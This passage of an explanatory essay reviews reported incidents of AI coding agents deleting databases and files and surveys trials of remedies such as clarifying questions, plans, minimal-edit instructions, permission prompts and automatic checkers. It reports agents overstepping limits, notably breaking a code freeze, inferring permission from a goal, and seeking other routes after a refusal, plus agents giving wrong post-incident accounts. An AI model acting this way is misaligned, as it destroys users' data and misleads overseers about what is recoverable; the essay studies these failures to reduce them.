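The agent later said that it had seen empty results from the database and "panicked". It may have believed that it was repairing something, or that the code freeze didn't cover the database. But Lemkin had asked it to get permission for any change, so it didn't need to guess whether he would approve. A more literal agent would have done better. The agent broke a constraint, which was also the most common kind of failure in Tang and colleagues' logs.

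### Technical faults, and a case that may not involve AI

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported the story and noted that the post had since disappeared. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the developer had told the agent to modify only a test copy, and that the deletion spread to the real files because of a Windows directory junction.

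A junction is a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another. If a test copy contains a junction to the real project, a command that deletes everything in the copy can follow the link and delete the real files too. The agent could have understood the instruction, tried to obey it and still destroyed the project. A careful engineer would have checked for links first, so the agent would still have made a mistake, but it would not have misunderstood what the developer meant. Someone who knew only the instruction and the result would probably conclude that the agent had ignored an explicit limit.

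This explanation is less certain than the ones for PocketOS or Replit. Without the original post, outsiders can't check whether there was a junction, how the developer first noticed the loss or how many files the developer recovered. The developer reportedly reacted with "This can't be real", so the loss was presumably obvious once they looked at the project.

Another technical fault had a similar result in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a variable collision. A variable collision happens when two parts of a program use the same name for different things, so a command meant for one folder can target another.

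The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the whole finished season of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, a month before its premiere, after a production company let it into the server that held the edit. This was the most widely reported loss of October 2026, but it may have had nothing to do with an agent. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that the broadcaster TV4 at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it didn't know about any AI involvement.

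Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the show by mistake, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could recut the series, but TV4 had to postpone the launch until 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* includes TV4's finding in the text, but its headline presents the deletion as an agent's mistake. The article also says there were no reports of what the agent's job on the server was.

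We therefore don't know whether this agent existed or, if it did, what anyone asked it to do and what it assumed it was allowed to do. TV4 has an interest in how people see the incident, but blaming a person and a failed backup doesn't obviously make the company look better than blaming an AI agent would. Unless better evidence appears, the case shouldn't count as an agent's error.

### Why quiet mistakes rarely become case reports

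Fowler found out about the eggs from an alert. The agent itself told Baude, Davidov and the website developer about their losses. They would probably have soon noticed anyway that something they needed was missing, as Lemkin did.

Agents reported these deletions, which is encouraging, but they may report plausible wrong guesses less readily. An agent that deletes the January draft when the user meant the March one has no sign of a mistake to report.

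A smaller incident is closer to this kind of quiet error. Rowe (2026) asked Claude to export a set of slides as a PDF and save it in the source file's folder. The folder already contained a PDF with the same name, and the new one overwrote it. Rowe had no backup and couldn't recover the old PDF. He writes that his prompt was clear but he hadn't thought carefully enough about what he was asking for.

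People who export slides again often want the new version to replace the old one, so overwriting the file was a reasonable reading of the request. It may also have happened only because the conversion script didn't check for an existing file. The folder still contained a PDF with the expected name, so nothing seemed to be missing. Rowe noticed within a day, but someone who rarely opened the old PDF might not have noticed for months.

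Even when people notice a quiet error, they have less reason to write about it, and journalists have less reason to report it. The table uses invented numbers to show how strong this selection effect could be.

| | Destructive wrong guesses | Quiet wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Number that occur | 50 | 950 |
| Number that users notice | 40 (80%) | 380 (40%) |
| Number that become public | 4 (10% of those noticed) | 0.4 (0.1% of those noticed) |

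In this example, only 5% of the wrong guesses are destructive, but they make up about 91% of the published ones. Someone who knew only the published cases would think that wrong guesses are usually destructive and that people almost always discover them.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

After a serious loss, users often want to know why the agent caused it. The PocketOS agent gave Crane a list of the safety rules it had broken and said it should have asked first. Baude's agent told him he was right to be angry and blamed its own carelessness. These statements read like admissions from a person who remembers what they did and why.

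A language model writes such an explanation after the event from the text available to it, which normally includes its instructions, the commands it ran and the user's question. The text may also include the reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion, unless the harness has removed or summarized it. The model has at best limited access to the computation behind its choice of command, so it has to infer a likely reason, much as a reader of the log would. The PocketOS agent could compare the deletion with its rules and identify which ones it had broken, but that doesn't show whether it had considered those rules and overridden them or had never connected them with the command.

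The wording of the user's question can also influence the answer. If Crane had asked "Why did you ignore your rules?", the question itself would have suggested an explanation. Training on human ratings encourages models to accept blame, since an angry user will probably prefer an apology to a technical excuse. And "panic" is a familiar explanation for human accidents, so a model could easily produce the word whatever had happened inside it. A simple check would be to copy the session several times and ask for the reason in different ways. If the agent blames panic in one copy and a confusing settings file in another, neither answer is strong evidence of the cause.

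Agents' statements after an incident can be wrong, even about facts that people can check. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but it did. Baude's agent told him that his files couldn't be restored, but Dropbox still had them. Baude's agent may have meant only that it couldn't restore them itself, since, as Cross points out, it couldn't access Dropbox's version history. Still, a user who believed either agent might have given up on recoverable data.

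The record from before a deletion is better evidence than the agent's later explanation. In the July 2026 case, the command itself shows that the agent gave Prisma the live database as the disposable one. Any reasoning an agent wrote before running a command is also useful, although it may leave out things that affected the choice. To find the cause, the company that makes the agent could recreate the situation and run it many times, changing one detail at a time. If PocketOS's agent stopped deleting the volume when there was no credential mismatch, that would support its account of why it acted.

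### What the cases cannot show

The egg purchase is the only case in which the agent clearly acted on a reading that a reasonable user could have meant. PocketOS's agent seems to have inferred permission from its goal, but few users would find that inference reasonable. These few cases give little support to the idea that plausible wrong guesses cause the worst losses. They can't rule it out either, because they aren't a random sample and the causes of several are uncertain.

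Case reports can't show how often agents destroy things, because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended without trouble. Suppose agents carry out ten million tasks a day and destroy something valuable in one task per million. That would produce ten incidents a day, enough for regular news coverage. If people then gave agents twice as many tasks and the rate fell by a quarter, there would be 15 incidents a day, even though each task had become safer.

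For the same reason, the cases can't show which agent is most dangerous. Claude was the model in most of the destructive incidents described here, but this may be because developers use it heavily for work on their own files and databases. Journalists may also look for more stories about a product that has recently been in the news.

The cases also can't show whether agents are more destructive than people doing the same work. People delete live databases and overwrite files too, and backups can fail no matter who made the mistake. If TV4's account is right, a person's mistake caused one of the most expensive losses in this group, and the loss probably wouldn't have attracted attention abroad if it hadn't first been reported as an AI agent's mistake.

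## Trials of ways to prevent or catch wrong guesses

Some of the people in those incidents recovered their data from a backup, which is often the last chance to undo a wrong guess. An agent can guard against wrong guesses earlier by asking before it acts, showing the user its plan, or keeping its changes small. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, but usually with simulated users or with people reviewing someone else's task.

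### Training an agent to ask useful questions

To decide whether a question is worth interrupting the user for, an agent has to estimate how much the answer would improve the result. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, trained an agent to make this estimate. In their example, an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive would help it choose, whereas asking which airline the user prefers would only tell it something about the user.

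To measure what a question is worth, the researchers stop a simulated task at one point and continue it several times from there, with the same hidden user goal each time. In some continuations, the agent first asks a particular question and gets an answer. In the others, it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking a question of its own. Then

value of the question = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

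For example, if runs with the question average 0.9 and runs without it average 0.6 (invented numbers), the question is worth 0.3. If both average 0.9, the question is worth nothing, even though the agent succeeded after asking it.

A small second model, the controller, learns to predict this value from the conversation. When the agent is in use, the controller has it ask the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. The agent learns from the same runs, so it also gets better at using the answers. In one travel task, the simulated user wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied this into a malformed search, while the trained one found a suitable itinerary.

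The researchers tested the method on Qwen3-4B, a small model, using a mix of vague and complete requests. The trained agent asked a question before answering 85.6% of the vague ones. An agent that always asked would score 100% on this measure, so a more important measure is how often the agent correctly decided whether to ask. The trained agent did so for 83.95% of all requests, compared with 65.74% for the untrained model and 77.47% for the best alternative method. An untrained model more than three times as large decided correctly for 70.06%.

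An agent can notice that a request is missing details and still fail to find out what they are. The trained agent recovered 67.58% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On another set of requests with missing information, it resolved every required point in only 34.87% of tasks.

A language model played the user in these tests, and questions carried no penalty unless the benchmark set one. An agent trained this way may therefore interrupt a real user for a tiny expected gain. The formula can include a penalty for each question, but someone would have to measure how much interruptions bother people.

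### Asking during long tasks

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave larger models a tool for asking questions during long tasks. They removed one or two pieces of information from each task, and a simulated user who knew the original request answered questions about only those pieces. On 100 tasks involving software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% at least once in three attempts without the tool and 78% with it. It had solved all 100 with complete instructions, which was a condition for including them.

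Models differed in how often they asked questions. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs, and its success rate stayed at 79%. But on simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs and gained only 6.5 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Pro asked in 18% and gained 4.8.

The researchers also added notes about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. The table shows the results of 300 runs with each note. The gain is the increase in the share of intermediate goals the agent reached.

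| Note about the user | Questions asked | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting to answer, so don't guess | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Very busy, so interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

Telling the agent that the user was waiting led to 80 more questions than giving no note, but gained only 2.3 points. Telling it that the user was very busy led to 62 fewer questions but lost 6.6 points. A sentence about the user's availability can change how often an agent asks, but the right number of questions depends on the user's patience, which can't be measured with a simulated user.

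Agents seemed to notice vague details less easily than missing ones, as with the goals in AM-Bench. Pu and colleagues report that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. A tool for asking questions may therefore help least when the agent already has a plausible interpretation of the request.

### Prompts that people approve without reading

Many agents also ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that few people read or understood the permission screens they saw when installing software.

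Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

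Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the checker the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people might look more carefully when their own files are at risk. The commands were also obviously dangerous. A wrong guess may involve an ordinary command aimed at the wrong file, which could be even harder to catch.

An automatic checker can sometimes stop an agent from acting on authorization it has only inferred. At Anthropic, an employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and the checker blocked Claude from using a role with full administrative control. But a checker that has access only to the request and the files can't determine which of two old drafts the user meant.

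Better approval prompts might help people who read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that prompts for single commands, the most common kind, give users less information than plans or previews of file changes.

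*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should show what the user could recover afterwards. For the folder of drafts, a useful prompt would include the January file's name and date and a warning that there is no other copy. The paper also points out that after a refusal, agents look for another way to do the same thing, which is a problem if the user objected to the aim rather than the method.

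### Plans and stated assumptions

Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Some of these rejections must come from users who changed their minds or wanted a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many misreadings people catch.

A plan or a restated request can reveal a misreading only if it includes the choice the agent has made. If the agent says "I'll delete the old draft," the user can't tell which draft it means, but "I'll delete the January draft and keep the March one" lets the user spot a wrong choice.

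In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking people questions about a plan makes them review it more critically. Each of 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a plausible error, such as a missing step. One group only clicked "Proceed". A second group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a third had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, and a fourth did both.

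People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, and those who considered changes to the plan accepted them most often. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that looking for assumptions works better than a simple button. Participants still found the questions about changes more helpful, so users' opinions may be a poor guide to which safeguard works.

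A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first, but its results may be reversed. In it, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of judging a plan correctly, compared with people who clicked "Proceed". But the ranking of the four groups was also the exact reverse of the original, and faulty plans were easier to judge than sound ones, the opposite of the unadjusted results. The statistical model may have predicted incorrect judgments instead of correct ones, in which case the assumptions question would have more than halved the odds of a mistake. Unless the researchers clear this up, the trial is weak evidence either way.

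The trial also leaves open how well plans reveal misread intent. Every group saw a plan, so the results can't show what difference a plan makes. The errors also conflicted with a written task that participants could consult, rather than with something only they knew.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users could work on an agent's plan before it acted and then help carry it out. They fixed some flawed plans this way, but the work was more mentally demanding. They also trusted plans that were convincing but wrong. Seeing a plan therefore gives users a chance to catch a wrong guess, but they may still miss the most plausible ones.

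### Instructions to change as little as possible

Telling an agent to make the smallest possible change is a simple way to limit scope creep, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 systems that repair software, using only patches that had solved the problem. On average, systems explicitly told to keep changes small changed 209% more lines than the developers had. Systems with no such instruction changed 191% more, so the instruction seemed to make little difference. Systems that only implied a preference for small changes did best, at 50% more.

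These systems also used different models and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instruction. Some teams may have added it because their system was already making large changes.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, ran a more direct test. They planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair. They then asked models to fix each function, with and without the clause "but keep as much of the original code as possible". They measured unnecessary editing as

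excess = (distance from the buggy code to the model's version) − (distance from the buggy code to the smallest repair)

Distance here is the share of code symbols that differ, so an excess of zero means the model changed no more than it had to. The clause lowered the average excess by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. The excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. The benefit was largest for models that had edited too much. GPT-5.5's excess at its high reasoning setting fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7's barely changed because its edits were already small.

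This is better evidence about the instruction itself, because each model did the same work with and without it. But the functions averaged about ten lines, and no repair needed changes to more than two of them. An agent working on a whole project makes many more decisions and may write new code after each failed test, so the instruction may have less effect there. It could also do harm if the user wants a thorough rewrite and the agent makes only a small repair.

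Luo and colleagues trained a small model called RECAP to rewrite an agent's finished patches more concisely. Across four repair systems, the original patches changed an average of 242% more lines than the developers' patches, and RECAP reduced that excess to 4%. The number of solved problems stayed the same or rose in almost every setting. When they instead asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the patches, each system solved 29 to 44 fewer problems.

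A smaller patch is easier to review, but it isn't necessarily closer to what the user meant. An agent that misunderstood "overdue" could charge the wrong customers by changing one line.

Reversible steps limit the harm from a wrong guess but don't make the guess less likely. An agent can move a file to a recycle bin, work on a copy or save the old version before each change. This takes storage and some time, and it works only if the user notices the error before the old version disappears. If the recycle bin empties after 30 days, a user who looks in the summer for a draft the agent deleted in January won't find it there.

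### Audits, summaries and backups

An agent can also review its own changes before handing them over. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify each block of changes in patches that had solved the problem and to remove any block they couldn't justify. The models found 35.5% of the unneeded code, and 65.7% of the blocks they removed were unneeded. The removals broke 1.8% of the patches. Another method removed every block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests. It found 67.3% of the unneeded code but broke about 11% of the patches.

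Neither method would reliably catch a misreading of the whole task. An agent that built infinite scrolling instead of numbered pages could easily justify the scrolling code, and its own tests would fail without that code.

A summary of what the agent changed and assumed gives the user a chance to notice such a misreading. In *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), ten experienced researchers and developers judged proposed changes with the evidence presented in different ways. With unorganized source fragments, 18 of 20 judgments met the study's standard for an adequate approval decision. When a ledger organized and linked the same evidence, all 20 did. The difference is only two judgments, and the high score with fragments left little room for improvement. The trial didn't test whether a summary written by the agent would mention assumptions the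 agent hadn't recognized as assumptions.

Backups work even if nobody notices the misreading in advance, though they can't undo a sent email or a purchase. The agent must not be able to delete them. Baude's agent couldn't reach the old versions in Dropbox, but another agent deleted a database and its snapshots together. Keeping the copies in a separate account with its own login would protect them from the agent, but it takes extra storage and is somewhat inconvenient. The owner should also test the backup occasionally, since a backup failed in the Swedish television case too.

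### What developers tell models about interpretation

AI companies also give their models general guidance on how to read instructions. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to consider the goals and unstated standards behind them. It also asks Claude to look for ways to avoid waiting for the user during long tasks, such as making its choices clear and reversible, but to take special care before destructive actions.

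The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tell models to consider the user's intent and the context as well as the literal wording. If the intent is still unclear, the model should give a robust answer or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. This is more specific than Anthropic's guidance about what to do when the model is unsure, though Anthropic's warns directly against reading too much into a request. Both leave the model to judge when a guess is safe enough.

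No published trial seems to show that these passages change how often models misread their users. OpenAI published its guidance before releasing GPT-5.6, which still exceeded users' intent more often than GPT-5.5 did in coding tests. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that a specific instruction in the prompt can change how a model edits code, but a general principle learned in training may work differently. A company could test this by training two copies of a model, one with these passages and one without, and comparing how often each acts on a wrong reading of real users' requests.
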